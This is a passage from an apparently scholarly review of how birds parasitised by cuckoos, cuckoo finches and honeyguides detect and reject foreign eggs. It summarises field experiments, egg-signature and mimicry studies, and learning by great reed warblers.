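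The warblers mobbed jays, which rob nests, and sparrowhawks, which eat adult warblers, about as often as before, so a general drop in defensiveness probably doesn't explain the change. Rejection hadn't become more harmful to their own eggs either, since the warblers lost or damaged them in a similar share of ejections.

Davies reports calculations showing that host defences declined too fast up to 1997 for natural selection alone to explain, although selection could have favoured more tolerant birds once cuckoos became rare. Thorogood and Davies add that the change over three decades was no larger than the differences among pairs facing different local risks in a single year. Individual birds can evidently change their behaviour by that much.

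Lindholm's comparison of four British reedbeds points the same way. Warblers accepted more model eggs at sites where cuckoos parasitised fewer nests. The sites are within about 300 kilometres of one another, and young reed warblers settle an average of nearly 50 kilometres from where they hatched, so the populations probably exchange genes too freely for each to evolve its own habits. Lindholm tried to test this directly by moving 35 warblers from Wicken Fen to Llangorse, but she could find only two of their nests. Both pairs accepted the model egg, as expected if warblers adjust to local conditions, but two nests are far too few to support a conclusion.

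Across Europe, reed warblers also reject more eggs where cuckoos are more common, and Thorogood and Davies found that rejection rises with parasitism about as steeply across these sites as at Wicken Fen. But their Wicken Fen data come from only three periods, which may have differed in other ways. Within 1985–86, pairs that laid when parasitism was higher tended to reject more often, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Most of the fall in egg rejection had happened by 1997, and the further drop by 2012 could be due to chance.

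Changes within a breeding season are harder to interpret. Reed warblers at Wicken Fen reject fewer eggs as the summer goes on, and in the 1980s parasitism declined over the summer too. But rejection fell just as steeply in 2012, when cuckoos were too rare to detect any seasonal change in parasitism. Birds that nest early may be older and know their own eggs better, or pairs may be less willing to abandon a clutch when little time remains to start another. However, Lindholm found no seasonal decline at Llangorse or Pannel Valley, where the season shortens in the same way but there is almost no parasitism. Tolman, Campobello and colleagues (2021), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Do Not Fine-Tune Mobbing Defenses During the Breeding Season*, found that mobbing does not follow the seasonal changes in risk at all.

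Other hosts are less flexible. In *An experimental test of host's life history traits modulation*, researchers in southern Spain manipulated how much danger magpies perceived from cuckoos. The magpies rejected 35 percent of model eggs when the risk appeared higher, 36 percent when there appeared to be none and 41 percent in the control group. Yan and Liang (2025), in *No effect of actual parasitism risk on egg rejection*, report a similar lack of response in two cuckoo hosts that breed side by side in China.

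Part of the explanation may be that some hosts have no useful sign to respond to. Female common cuckoos tend to specialise on one host in a given habitat, so a cuckoo in a reedbed threatens reed warblers in particular. Cowbirds use many hosts, and Thorogood and Davies suggest that seeing many cowbirds is therefore a weaker sign of the risk to any one species.

Rejection can also change for reasons other than suspicion. Green-backed tits in south-western China cover their eggs with moss and other nest material until the clutch is complete. In *Divergent Egg‐Rejection Strategies Between Laying and Incubation Periods in the Green‐Backed Tit*, Ye and Yang (2026) put a white finch egg into each of 16 nests during laying. The tits accepted all the finch eggs until they began incubating and uncovered the clutch. They then rejected 94 percent of them, most likely because they could now see them.

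### One foreign egg makes the next more suspect

A host can also learn about the danger from the eggs themselves. In *Experimental shift in hosts' acceptance threshold of inaccurate-mimic brood parasite eggs*, Hauber, Moskát and Bán (2006) painted great reed warblers' own eggs. The warblers usually accepted eggs with extra spots on the original background colour. But warblers that had already rejected an obviously odd egg, with its background completely painted over, rejected the spotted eggs too. This change happened while the female was laying a single clutch, so it can't have been genetic.

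Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with grey bushchats, small songbirds that are common cuckoo hosts in south-western China. Bushchats lay blue eggs. When the researchers added a blue model egg to each of 18 nests, the birds rejected it at only one. At another 11 nests, the researchers first added a plain white finch egg, waited for the bushchats to throw it out and then added the blue model. These birds rejected the blue egg at six of the 11 nests, or 55 percent.

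The samples are small, and the 11 pairs received their blue egg later in incubation than the 18 did. This gave the 11 pairs more time to learn what their own eggs looked like, which might have made the blue model easier to spot. But the delay should also have made them more tolerant, because a parasite's egg that arrives halfway through incubation is less likely to hatch in time to do harm. To separate the effects of time and experience, Li and colleagues would have needed a group that accepted the white egg and then received a blue one, but too few bushchats accepted the white egg.

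Both experiments fit Reeve's model, in which the threshold shifts with the risk. A host that adjusts this way is better protected against good copies after it has met a bad one. It is also more likely to reject its own odd eggs while the suspicion lasts, and neither study measured how long that is.

### Recognising an egg and keeping it anyway

Warblers that tolerate foreign eggs where there are no cuckoos may still notice them. Lindholm added model eggs to nests at Llangorse and Pannel Valley and watched how the warblers responded. Some gripped the reeds with their feet and hammered at the model with their bills, up to 100 times in half an hour, so they had plainly recognised it. Yet birds that pecked a model egg at these sites were as likely to keep it as to reject it, whereas those that pecked one at Wicken Fen went on to reject it.

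The models were solid resin, so perhaps the birds at Llangorse kept them only because they couldn't break them. Lindholm tested this by painting one of the warblers' own eggs brown, so that it looked foreign but could be punctured. The Llangorse birds rejected significantly more of these than of the resin models, and about as many as the Wicken Fen birds did. Warblers at the two sites therefore seem equally good at noticing an odd egg, but the Llangorse birds put less effort into getting rid of it because a long struggle isn't worthwhile where there are no cuckoos.

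The Daurian redstart, another cuckoo host, allows a more controlled test. Redstarts in north-eastern China lay their first clutch before the cuckoos arrive from migration, so researchers can decide which of them encounter signs of a cuckoo. In *The mere presence of cuckoos in breeding area alters egg-ejection decisions* (2022), they put out stuffed cuckoos and played cuckoo calls in some areas, and did the same with harmless hoopoes in others. Females in both areas were equally likely to recognise a foreign egg, but those in the cuckoo areas were more likely to eject an egg they had recognised.

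Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Egg‐Inspection Frequency Predicts Egg Recognition but Not Ejection in a Cuckoo Host*, describe earlier work on these redstarts in which every female that recognised a foreign egg ejected it when the risk was high, but half kept it when there was no risk. To test whether looking more carefully helps, they filmed 96 females before and after adding a model cuckoo egg. They took pecking at the model as a sign of recognition, since the redstarts never pecked their own eggs. The females inspected the clutch about nine times in the hour before the egg was added and 15 times in the hour after. Those that looked more often, or for longer, were more likely to peck the model but no more likely to eject it.

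The second half of that result is weak. Only nine of the 89 females whose decision is known kept the egg, so there was little variation for inspection to explain. Pecking is also an incomplete measure of recognition. Seventy females pecked the model during filming but 80 ejected it, so at least ten ejected an egg they were not filmed pecking.

Another population of the same species may behave differently. In *Seasonal variation in the risk of cuckoo parasitism*, Wan, Zhong and colleagues found that neither nest defence nor egg rejection changed with the seasonal risk. So even within a species, we can't assume that greater danger will make hosts act on what they notice.

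### Warnings from the neighbours

A cuckoo spends so little time at a nest that most warblers would learn about it too late if they relied only on seeing it there. But reed warblers nest close together and mob cuckoos noisily, with rasping calls and snapping bills, so a pair can find out about a cuckoo on the territory next door. Thorogood and Davies report from earlier experiments that 30 percent more pairs mob a cuckoo after watching their neighbours mob one. One pair's encounter puts others on guard, somewhat like a shared incident report.

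In 2013 and 2014, when cuckoos parasitised only about 5 percent of nests at Wicken Fen, experimenters there tested whether such warnings also affect egg rejection. They showed each of 82 pairs a wooden model at its own nest and another on a neighbour's territory, where recorded alarm calls drew the pair over to look. Each model was either a cuckoo or a harmless green parrot. The experimenters then drew brown spots on one of the pair's own eggs.

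Only 14 pairs rejected an egg. The rejection rate rose significantly only among pairs that had seen a cuckoo both at their own nest and at a neighbour's, not among those that had seen one at just one of the two. In a second experiment, with 32 pairs, those that saw a cuckoo twice at their own nest rejected fewer eggs than those that saw it once at each nest, so the effect did not come simply from seeing a cuckoo twice.

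This fits the earlier arithmetic. When few nests have cuckoo eggs, one weak sign leaves the risk too low to justify rejection, but two signs from different sources may raise it enough. This may also explain why a stuffed cuckoo was enough to prompt rejection in 1985. Cuckoos were at about a fifth of nests then, so most warblers would already have heard their neighbours' alarms.

Alarm calls can also harm hosts by attracting cuckoos. *Host alarm calls attract the unwanted attention* reports this effect from an experiment at 51 great reed warbler nests in Hungary, which compared cuckoo activity during two minutes of silence and two minutes of mobbing. On balance, calling may still benefit reed warblers. In *Evolutionary significance of antiparasite, antipredator and learning phenotypes of avian nest defence*, the pairs that gave the most rasping calls at a model parasite escaped parasitism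 more often than quieter pairs. This is only a correlation, and the noisy pairs may have had other advantages.

### How parasites corrupt the warning

If hosts become stricter after seeing a parasite, a parasite benefits from not looking like one. The common cuckoo is usually grey above and barred below, much like a sparrowhawk. A warbler that goes close enough to check which bird it is could be killed if it is a sparrowhawk. Thorogood and Davies count this risk among the disadvantages of mobbing.

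The disguise depends on the host fearing hawks. Attwood, Lund and colleagues (2023), in *Aggressive hosts are undeterred by a cuckoo's hawk mimicry*, put models of cuckoos and hawks near the nests of fork-tailed drongos, aggressive hosts of the African cuckoo. The drongos attacked both fiercely. Sound can also mislead hosts. *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior* reports that the female's call can make hosts leave the nest, but Sulej, Charalambidou and Golawski (2025), in *Red-backed Shrikes (Lanius collurio) resist acoustic mimicry by the Common Cuckoo*, found that shrikes resist this trick.

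Some female common cuckoos are reddish brown instead of grey. *Color plumage polymorphism and predator mimicry in brood parasites* examines the idea that they imitate kestrels. Another proposal is that they benefit from being rare. Warblers that learn from their neighbours' alarms to watch for grey cuckoos may miss a brown one, at least until brown cuckoos become common enough for warblers to learn about them too. However, in films of cuckoos approaching great reed warbler nests, the two forms did not differ significantly in how often they got in.

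The female cuckoo finch of Africa is a streaky brown bird that looks very similar to the harmless females of several common weavers, including the southern red bishop. Feeney, Troscianko and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird*, compared museum skins using a model of how birds see. In colour and pattern, female cuckoo finches were closer to the weavers than to their own nearest relatives, which suggests that the likeness is not just due to shared ancestry. The model also predicted that a host could not tell the female cuckoo finch's colours from a weaver's, even in good light.

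The researchers then tested this on tawny-flanked prinias, small warbler-like birds that are the cuckoo finch's main host in southern Zambia. They showed 15 pairs four models, one at a time, 1.5 metres from the nest: a male and a female cuckoo finch, and a male and a female bishop. The prinias gave as many alarm calls at the female bishop as at the female cuckoo finch and mobbed both for equally long. They were much less aggressive to the males, which look quite different.

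In a second experiment, the researchers showed each of 51 other pairs one model, then replaced one of the pair's eggs with an egg from another prinia's nest. About 58 percent of pairs rejected an egg after seeing a female cuckoo finch, 62.5 percent after a female bishop and 39 percent after a male bishop. The prinias could not tell female cuckoo finches from female bishops, but they treated both as a threat, so the resemblance did not help the cuckoo finch, at least this close to the nest.

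That policy risks false alarms. Birdwatchers in southern Africa report each of these weavers at least ten times as often as cuckoo finches, so most of the streaky brown females a prinia sees are probably harmless. Two pairs in the experiment each threw out one of their own eggs instead of the foreign one, and both had seen a female bishop. Two eggs are too few to show that bishops cause more mistakes than cuckoo finches, but they show how a false alarm can lead a host to reject its own egg.

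Feeney and colleagues think it is worthwhile for prinias to treat both female cuckoo finches and the females they resemble as threats, because cuckoo finches target about 19 percent of nests in the area every year. Where cuckoo finches are rarer, the researchers expect prinias to ignore both, so the disguise should work there.

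## Can hosts detect near-perfect mimicry?

The cuckoo finch's eggs also closely resemble those of the prinias and other small warblers that raise its young. Even a very suspicious host has little basis for rejecting an egg that looks like its own. How hosts cope with such close mimicry depends on how egg rejection and mimicry have evolved in response to each other.

### From odd eggs to egg signatures

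The escalation begins with a host that accepts any egg and a parasite whose eggs look nothing like the host's. Suppose some hosts start to throw out very odd eggs. They raise more young than their neighbours, so the habit spreads. Parasites whose eggs look a little more like the host's then lose fewer of them. Over generations, the parasite's eggs become better copies, and a crude check catches fewer of them.

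*How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* (Spottiswoode and Stevens, 2011) describes two ways hosts can respond to mimicry. They can evolve finer discrimination, so that they reject eggs with smaller differences from their own, or their eggs can change. A female whose eggs are an unusual colour is safer because most parasitic eggs mimic the common kind. Her descendants keep this advantage until their eggs become common enough for parasites to match them, and then another rare kind does better. Over enough time, the females in a population come to lay very different eggs from one another.

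In *Are Cuckoos Maximizing Egg Mimicry by Selecting Host Individuals*, Antonov, Stokke and colleagues (2012) add that the eggs within a clutch should become more alike, because a foreign egg is easier to spot in a uniform clutch. An egg signature is a colour and pattern that is consistent across one female's eggs and differs between females.

The common cuckoo provides evidence for the first steps. Each of its host-specific lineages lays its own type of egg. According to Spottiswoode and Stevens, the lineages whose hosts reject more foreign eggs lay better copies of the host's eggs. Among the cuckoo's main hosts in Britain, only the dunnock has eggs that cuckoos don't mimic well. Dunnock eggs are plain bright blue, and the cuckoos that use dunnocks lay pale speckled eggs that anyone can pick out. But dunnocks keep foreign eggs of almost any appearance, so a cuckoo would gain nothing by laying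 a bluer egg. This supports the explanation that host rejection drives mimicry.

This comparison between hosts can't show whether hosts or parasites changed first, and each should influence the other in any case. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* models the host's threshold and the parasite's mimicry as evolving together. In the model, the more hosts learn from experience, the less difference they come to tolerate and the closer the parasite's mimicry becomes. Higher parasitism rates also make the hosts less tolerant.

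Similar evidence suggests that egg patterns act as signatures, which help hosts recognise their own eggs. Among the common cuckoo's hosts, species that reject more eggs have slightly more variation between clutches and slightly less within them. Spottiswoode and Stevens also cite the village weaver, an African bird that people have introduced to places without its parasite, the diederik cuckoo. Its eggs have become less varied there, as expected if variety is mainly a defence. The change may also have given the eggs better protection from the sun, which suggests that varied signatures have disadvantages.

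Spottiswoode and Stevens compared the two responses in three warbler species in southern Zambia. They took ten measurements of each egg's colour, brightness and pattern, and combined them into a single distance between any two eggs. They put eggs into the nests of other females of the same species and recorded which ones the hosts rejected. Their index of each species' discrimination was the distance that three quarters of the rejected eggs exceeded.

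| Host | Average distance between eggs of different females | Distance at which hosts begin to reject | Cuckoo finch eggs that hosts would reject, by simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tawny-flanked prinia | 0.65 | 0.47 | 49% |
| Rattling cisticola | 0.46 | 0.37 | No parasitism at this site |
| Red-faced cisticola | 0.38 | 0.28 | 52% |

Prinias have the most varied eggs but the crudest discrimination, while red-faced cisticolas have the least varied eggs but the finest discrimination. Both should catch about half of the cuckoo finch's eggs. This makes sense because a host that already catches many foreign eggs through either varied eggs or fine discrimination gains less from improving the other. The estimate for red-faced cisticolas is uncertain because the researchers had only seven cuckoo finch eggs from their nests.

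The rattling cisticola is intermediate in both respects, and none of 211 breeding records from the site includes a cuckoo finch egg. Spottiswoode and Stevens think it is probably a former host whose defences ended the parasitism. This is a guess about the past, but cuckoo finches do parasitise the species elsewhere in Africa.

### Near-perfect copies in drongo nests

In *When perfection isn't enough*, Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023) tested how well signatures work when the parasite's copies are nearly perfect. They studied fork-tailed drongos and African cuckoos, also in southern Zambia. Drongo eggs range from white to reddish brown and may be plain, speckled or blotched, but each female lays one type all her life. Cuckoo eggs cover the same range. Even the researchers sometimes overlooked a cuckoo's egg until it hatched.

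Researchers first compared cuckoo and drongo eggs using a model of how birds see colour. The model measures contrast in just noticeable differences, and a bird should not be able to see a contrast smaller than one. The average cuckoo egg and the average drongo egg differed by 0.12 in colour and 0.56 in brightness. Only one of four pattern measures differed significantly. Cuckoo eggs had somewhat more extensive markings, probably because more of them were blotched.

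The researchers also used a statistical classifier to sort the eggs by species from the measurements. It correctly identified about 65 percent of cuckoo eggs and 67 percent of drongo eggs, where guessing would give 50. A drongo that knew only what drongo eggs look like in general would therefore do little better than chance. By comparison, a similar classifier correctly identified 87 percent of cuckoo finch eggs and 73 percent of prinia eggs.

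A drongo only has to know its own eggs. The cuckoo doesn't know which drongo's nest it is laying in, so its egg may be an excellent copy of one drongo's eggs but end up in the nest of another whose eggs look different.

To find out what drongos reject, Lund and colleagues swapped one egg in each of 114 nests for an egg from another drongo's nest. The drongos rejected 76 of the foreign eggs and accepted 38. In six trials they threw out one of their own eggs, four times instead of the foreign egg and twice along with it. Their strictness as hosts evidently leads them to lose some of their own eggs.

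The researchers had chosen many eggs that resembled the clutch, because drongos would have rejected nearly all eggs chosen at random and left too few acceptances to analyse. They used the results to build a statistical model that predicts the chance of rejection from the difference in pattern. No single feature predicted rejection as well as the overall difference across five measures of pattern. Drongos seem able to respond to whichever feature distinguishes a particular egg from their own, which is useful when the parasite's eggs don't differ from theirs in any consistent way.

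Finally, the researchers paired real cuckoo eggs with real drongo eggs at random 1,000 times and applied the model to each pair. The model predicted that drongos would reject 93.7 percent of the cuckoo eggs. When the researchers removed the differences between females by replacing every egg with the average egg of its species, predicted rejection fell to 35.9 percent. Most of the drongos' protection therefore comes from those differences.

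The 93.7 percent is a model's prediction, not an observed rejection rate for cuckoo eggs. The model was fitted to experiments with other drongos' eggs and explains only about 30 percent of the variation in the birds' responses. The sample of cuckoo eggs was also small, at 28. The difference between 93.7 and 35.9 percent is more reliable than either number alone, because both use the same model and the same cuckoos.

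Another reason to doubt the exact figure is that it implies cuckoos produce very few fledglings. If a female cuckoo lays 20 eggs a year and drongos accept 6.3 percent of them, that is 1.26 eggs. Only about a fifth of drongo nests at the site survive, so she would produce 0.25 fledglings a year, or about two over a life of eight or nine years. A common cuckoo that lays as many eggs produces an estimated 5.4 fledglings a year.

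For a population to hold steady, the average female must produce two offspring that survive to breed, and some fledglings always die before then. A rejection rate this high would not sustain the cuckoo population at this site. Yet the African cuckoo is fairly common across its range. Lund and colleagues suggest that it may have evolved a slow life history, with few young each year over a long life, or that cuckoos keep arriving from areas where drongos are easier to fool. The first explanation would require cuckoos to live longer than eight or nine years. The predicted rejection rate may also be too high.

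Not every host that rejects foreign eggs would do so well against a perfect copy. Yan, Wang and Liang (2025), in *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, put three kinds of egg into the nests of Oriental reed warblers. The warblers rejected 35 of 37 plain budgerigar eggs and 27 of 37 budgerigar eggs with painted spots, but accepted all 30 eggs from other Oriental reed warblers. They may recognize their species' eggs but not their own, or they may notice the difference but be too unsure to reject the egg. Either way, a cuckoo that matched their eggs as closely as the African cuckoo matches its host's would probably succeed in nearly every nest.

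### Can a cuckoo find a nest that suits its egg?

The drongo simulation pairs eggs at random, so it assumes that cuckoos don't choose nests by how well the eggs match. The University of Cape Town's *Drongo egg ‘signatures’ are an effective defence against near-perfect mimicry* (2023) states that African cuckoos can't pick out drongo clutches that match their own eggs. This assumption matters because if one nest in 16 would accept a given egg, a cuckoo that could inspect ten nests and recognise a match would find a suitable nest nearly half the time.

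At least one cuckoo species chooses host nests whose eggs resemble its own. Zhang, Santema and colleagues (*Experimental evidence that cuckoos choose host nests following an egg matching strategy*, 2023) studied Daurian redstarts in north-eastern China, where some females lay blue eggs and others pink. Common cuckoos there lay pale blue eggs, which redstarts with pink eggs reject much more often than redstarts with blue eggs do. Over three seasons, cuckoos parasitised 19.3 percent of blue clutches and 7.9 percent of pink ones.

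Those percentages could be misleading, because a redstart with pink eggs might remove a cuckoo's egg before anyone sees it. So the researchers placed two old nests in boxes beside each of 134 active redstart nests, one with blue eggs and one with pink, and added an egg to each every day as the redstart laid her own. They checked all the boxes twice a day. Cuckoos laid in 22 of these groups of three nests, and chose a nest with blue eggs in 20 of them. Where the active nest had pink eggs, seven of nine cuckoos laid in the untended nest with blue eggs beside it.

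Blue-egg redstarts don't lay larger clutches or raise more young, so cuckoos are probably not choosing them as better foster parents. The cuckoos may not be comparing the redstarts' eggs with their own either. A simple preference for blue would explain their choice, and it could have evolved because cuckoos that laid among blue eggs left more offspring.

Studies of other species have found mixed results. Cuckoo eggs match the host's eggs better in parasitised nests than in unparasitised ones among reed warblers and great reed warblers, but not among marsh warblers. The plaintive cuckoo and its host, the common tailorbird, both lay two types of egg. Tailorbirds accept all foreign eggs of their own type and reject nearly all of the other, so choosing nests with matching eggs would greatly help the cuckoo. Yet in an earlier experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, plaintive cuckoos laid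 without regard to type. Zhang and colleagues suggest that cuckoos can be selective only where nests are plentiful. Their own site had about 250 nests for some 10 to 15 cuckoos.

Choosing among drongo nests would be harder, because drongo eggs vary continuously in several respects and a preference for one colour would not help much. As Antonov and colleagues point out, a parasite that looks for a match needs to know what its own eggs look like, but nobody has shown that cuckoos do.

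### Eggs that come in six kinds

In the egg swaps by Dixit and colleagues, the zitting cisticola, another of the cuckoo finch's hosts, made fewer errors of both kinds than three related species, probably because of how its eggs vary. The eggs have a blue or white background, and their markings are either small speckles or large blotches, and either pale or dark. Only six of the eight possible combinations occur, because no female lays eggs with dark blotches. The researchers confirmed with a cluster analysis that each feature falls into two groups, with few eggs in between.

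In the 90 trials, the birds kept almost exactly to these categories.

| Foreign egg | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| In a different category from the host's eggs | 51 | 1 |
| In the same category | 3 | 35 |

The cisticolas almost always decided within a day, while other hosts sometimes took several. Differences in the three features explained 70 percent of the variation in egg rejection, which is a lot for such a field experiment.

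The cisticolas' overall acceptance rate of 40 percent understates how well they detect foreign eggs, because the test was harder than real parasitism. The researchers had to use whatever eggs were available, and 42 percent of those eggs were in the host's own category. If the six categories were equally common and the eggs came at random, only one egg in six would be in the host's category, and at the rates in the table the cisticolas would accept about 17 percent of all the eggs.

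Dixit and colleagues made the correction more carefully by combining a statistical model of each species' responses with photographs and colour measurements of real cuckoo finch eggs. They estimated that zitting cisticolas accept 15.2 percent of the parasite's eggs and prinias 34.7 percent. These estimates depend heavily on the model and the eggs used. Spottiswoode and Stevens, who worked in the same district with different experiments and measurements, put the figure for prinias at about half. The difference between the two hosts is probably too large to be an artefact, although the sample from cisticola nests contained only 34 parasitic eggs.

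The advantage of categories follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a host's eggs fall into n equally common categories, and that each female keeps every egg in her own category and rejects every other egg. Suppose also that parasites lay without regard to category. A parasite's egg then has a 1 in n chance of reaching a nest where it matches, and the host accepts it only there. If P is the parasitism rate, the share of all nests in which the host makes an acceptance error is

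P × 1/n = P/n.

With two categories and half of the nests parasitised, a quarter of all nests contain an accepted parasite. With six categories, hosts accept one parasitic egg in six, or 16.7 percent, close to the 15.2 percent estimated for real cuckoo finch eggs.

The parasite can't improve on this by changing its own mix of eggs. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the shares of hosts in each category, and q₁, q₂ and so on the shares of parasitic eggs. The chance of a match is

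h₁q₁ + h₂q₂ + … + hₙqₙ.

If every h is 1/n, this sum is 1/n whatever the parasite lays, because the q's add up to one. But if 40 percent of hosts belonged to a single category, parasites that laid only that category's eggs would match 40 percent of nests. Hosts in the rarer categories would then do better and become more common. This pressure should help keep the categories roughly equally common, as they are in zitting cisticolas.

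Rejection errors don't appear in the formula because a female's own eggs all belong to one category. Females in a population with more categories catch more foreign eggs without becoming less tolerant of their own, which avoids the usual trade-off between the two errors. If there are enough categories that P/n is lower than the acceptance errors of a host with continuous variation, the host with categories makes fewer errors of both kinds.

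A cisticola can reject five out of six parasitic eggs even when the host's and the parasite's eggs have the same distribution, because it compares each egg with those of one female. In the usual signal detection model, no rule would beat guessing under that condition. To catch the remaining sixth, a cisticola would have to judge small differences between eggs of the same kind. The trade-off then returns, because it would start to reject some of its own eggs.

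Hosts can benefit from having distinct categories of egg even if they use an ordinary threshold to reject eggs. Dixit and colleagues simulated two populations with the same total amount of variation, one with a single peak of common egg types and the other with two peaks and a gap between them. At intermediate thresholds, hosts in the two-peaked population accepted fewer parasitic eggs and made no more rejection errors. These hosts can relax their threshold to avoid rejecting their own unusual eggs and still accept few extra parasitic eggs, because few eggs lie in the gap. *Coevolution in Action* describes a possible case in parrotbills, whose eggs are white, pale blue or blue. The birds accepted most foreign eggs below a certain colour contrast with their own and rejected most eggs above it.

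The evidence that categories cause the cisticola's low error rates is still thin. The study compares four species, only one of which has categories in every feature it uses, and that species may differ from the others in some other way that affects its error rates. Better discrimination also remains a possible explanation. Dixit and colleagues think it is unlikely, because better discrimination should reduce acceptance errors and increase rejection errors. That is true if better discrimination means a stricter threshold, but a bird that sees differences more accurately could make fewer errors of both kinds.

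How often hosts reject their own eggs by mistake is also uncertain. The statistical model predicts that zitting cisticolas would throw out 11.0 percent of their own eggs, barely less than it predicts for croaking cisticolas, whose eggs have categories in colour but not in pattern. Yet the birds made only one such error in 90 trials. They may recognise their own eggs by features that the researchers didn't measure, or the foreign egg may have drawn attention away from the host's own odd ones. If the foreign egg did distract them, the error rate could be higher in nests without one, which this experiment did not include.

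Prinias and red-faced cisticolas don't have categories, despite these advantages. One possible reason is that a population's categories can disappear. If parasites copy only blue and white eggs, a female that lays something in between is safer than her neighbours, and as her descendants multiply they fill the gap. Complicated patterns, which are harder to copy, may also tend to vary continuously because many genes affect them.

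### Bluer and browner eggs

Most of this work measures only how much two eggs differ. In the thrush experiments mentioned earlier, Hanley, Grim and colleagues (2017, *Egg discrimination along a gradient of natural variation in eggshell coloration*) tested whether the direction of the difference matters too. They put one painted model egg into each of 82 blackbird nests in the Czech Republic and 52 American robin nests in New York State. Some models ranged from blue-green to brown, as natural birds' eggs do, and others ranged from green to purple, a series that doesn't occur in nature.

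A bird that responds only to the size of a color difference should reject an egg bluer than its own as often as one that is browner by the same amount. Robins rejected about 78 percent of the browner eggs and fewer than 1 percent of the bluer ones. Blackbirds rejected 87 percent of the browner eggs and 66 percent of the bluer ones. Neither species' responses changed predictably across eggs ranging from green to purple. A model based on the direction of the color difference explained the robins' choices more than 200,000 times better than one based on its size, but only about four times better for the blackbirds.

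The evidence for a one-sided rule is very strong in robins and modest in blackbirds. The blackbirds' fitted curve implies that they would reject more than half of the model eggs that matched their own in colour, so they must have responded to something else as well, perhaps the absence of spots.

The one-sided rule makes sense for robins because their own eggs are plain blue-green, while cowbird eggs are beige and spotted. An egg bluer than the robin's own is therefore unlikely to be a cowbird's, and the robin loses little by keeping it. Robins began to reject more than half of the model eggs when the models were only slightly browner than their own eggs, and still far from the colour of a typical cowbird egg. *Which egg features predict egg rejection responses in American robins?* repeated a 1982 experiment and also found that robins rejected models more often if they were beige, spotted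 or small, like cowbird eggs.

Not all hosts share this bias. *Geographical Variation in Egg Rejection by Azure‐Winged Magpies*, a recent study from China, found that azure-winged magpies rejected red and blue models about equally often. It also lists bush warblers, green-backed tits and barn swallows as hosts that reject fewer brown or reddish eggs.

A one-sided rule works only while the parasite's eggs differ from the host's in a consistent direction. It would be useless to a drongo, since the cuckoo eggs in its nest may be paler or darker, plainer or more heavily marked than its own. The rule also leaves a host exposed to any new parasite whose eggs differ in the opposite direction.

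### When mimicry has nothing to do with the host

The greater honeyguide shows that good mimicry can evolve without hosts rejecting bad copies, although biologists often take such mimicry as a sign of rejection. Honeyguides that use larger hosts lay larger eggs, and the shape of their eggs also varies with the host's. Many of these nests are in dark holes, where size and shape should be more useful than colour for recognising a foreign egg. Even so, the match does not establish that hosts feel for eggs of the wrong size and throw them out.

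Spottiswoode (2013), in *A brood parasite selects for its own egg traits*, tested this in Zambia with little bee-eaters, the honeyguide's most common host there. She added white or off-white eggs from doves, kingfishers and woodpeckers to 46 clutches. Many were more than twice the volume of a bee-eater's egg. The bee-eaters accepted the added eggs in 45 of the 46 clutches.

The honeyguides were less tolerant of foreign eggs. More than one female often uses the same nest, and 35 percent of parasitised nests contained at least two honeyguide eggs. A honeyguide chick kills every other chick in the nest, so a laying female gains by puncturing any honeyguide egg already there. In 27 nests that honeyguides visited after Spottiswoode had added a foreign egg, they punctured that egg 23.5 times on average, compared with 11.4 times for the bee-eaters' own eggs. The difference remained after she allowed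 for shell thickness and for surface area, since a larger egg is easier to hit in the dark.

A honeyguide egg that feels more like a bee-eater's is therefore more likely to escape the next honeyguide. Of 18 honeyguide eggs laid first in nests that received two or more, none survived until close to hatching, while a quarter of the second eggs did. Competition between parasites can explain why honeyguides that use bee-eaters lay small eggs, although their average egg is still about 60 percent larger than the bee-eater's. Spottiswoode only found an effect of size, so the match in shape needs some other explanation.

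Bee-eaters can defend themselves against honeyguides. Spottiswoode and Koorevaar found that honeyguides visited 113 of 172 nests and that the bee-eaters deserted 64 of those. They also often throw out the whole clutch. It isn't clear what prompts these responses. In *The sight of an adult brood parasite near the nest*, Tong, Horrocks and Spottiswoode (2015) expected that a foreign egg and the sight of a honeyguide would together be enough. Many bee-eaters mobbed a stuffed honeyguide but ignored a stuffed barbet, which is a harmless bird, so they recognised the threat. But seeing the honeyguide did not make them reject the foreign egg. Spottiswoode suggests that heavily punctured eggs may be the cue. If so, bee-eaters detect the honeyguide by the damage to their own eggs, and better mimicry would not help it escape notice.

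## How do hosts learn what is theirs, and why do they feed foreign chicks?

To recognise a foreign egg, a host needs something to compare it with. It could throw out whichever egg is in the minority, which requires no memory, but it would then throw out its own eggs once foreign ones outnumbered them. A host that relies instead on a learned template will misidentify eggs if it learned from the wrong ones.

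### Learning from the first clutch

The great reed warblers at Nagano seem to recognize their own eggs by a template, which younger females have not finished forming. Females that nested early in the season rejected 27 of 32 cuckoo eggs, while those that nested mid-season rejected 12 of 37. Mid-season females are younger on average. Lotem and colleagues found that 62 of 96 still had juvenile tail feathers, compared with 10 of 87 early nesters. Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1992), in *Rejection of cuckoo eggs in relation to host age*, had already suggested that young females accept odd eggs because they are still learning how much their own eggs vary.

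To test this, the researchers controlled which eggs a female saw. In one group of nests, they waited until the fifth morning of laying, when the female had seen most of her clutch, and replaced one egg with one painted dark brown. In another group, they replaced every egg with a brown one soon after the female laid it, so she hardly saw her own eggs and ended up with four brown ones. If a female was still incubating brown eggs three days after the clutch was complete, they gave her back one of her own.

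| Females that rejected the brown eggs | One egg replaced | All eggs replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Early nesters (mostly older) | 19 of 19 | 18 of 19 |
| Mid-season nesters (more of them young) | 12 of 13 | 10 of 17 |

The early nesters can't have been following the minority rule, because most of them rejected brown eggs even when the nest held nothing else. They probably remembered their eggs from an earlier year. Four sat on the brown clutch for three days, but three of these threw out all the brown eggs within 36 hours of getting one of their own back. Of eight mid-season females in the same position, only one did so, and she took more than 72 hours.

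In a second experiment, the researchers tested females with a single egg painted light brown. Among mid-season females in their first nest of the year, 22 of 32 rejected it. The researchers let other mid-season females incubate their own clutch for six days, removed it, and put the painted egg in their next nest. Of these females, 20 of 22 rejected it (p = 0.05). Early nesters did not improve between nests, presumably because they already knew their eggs. Maturation between nests could explain the younger females' improvement, but not the results of the first experiment, in which every female was on her first clutch of the season.

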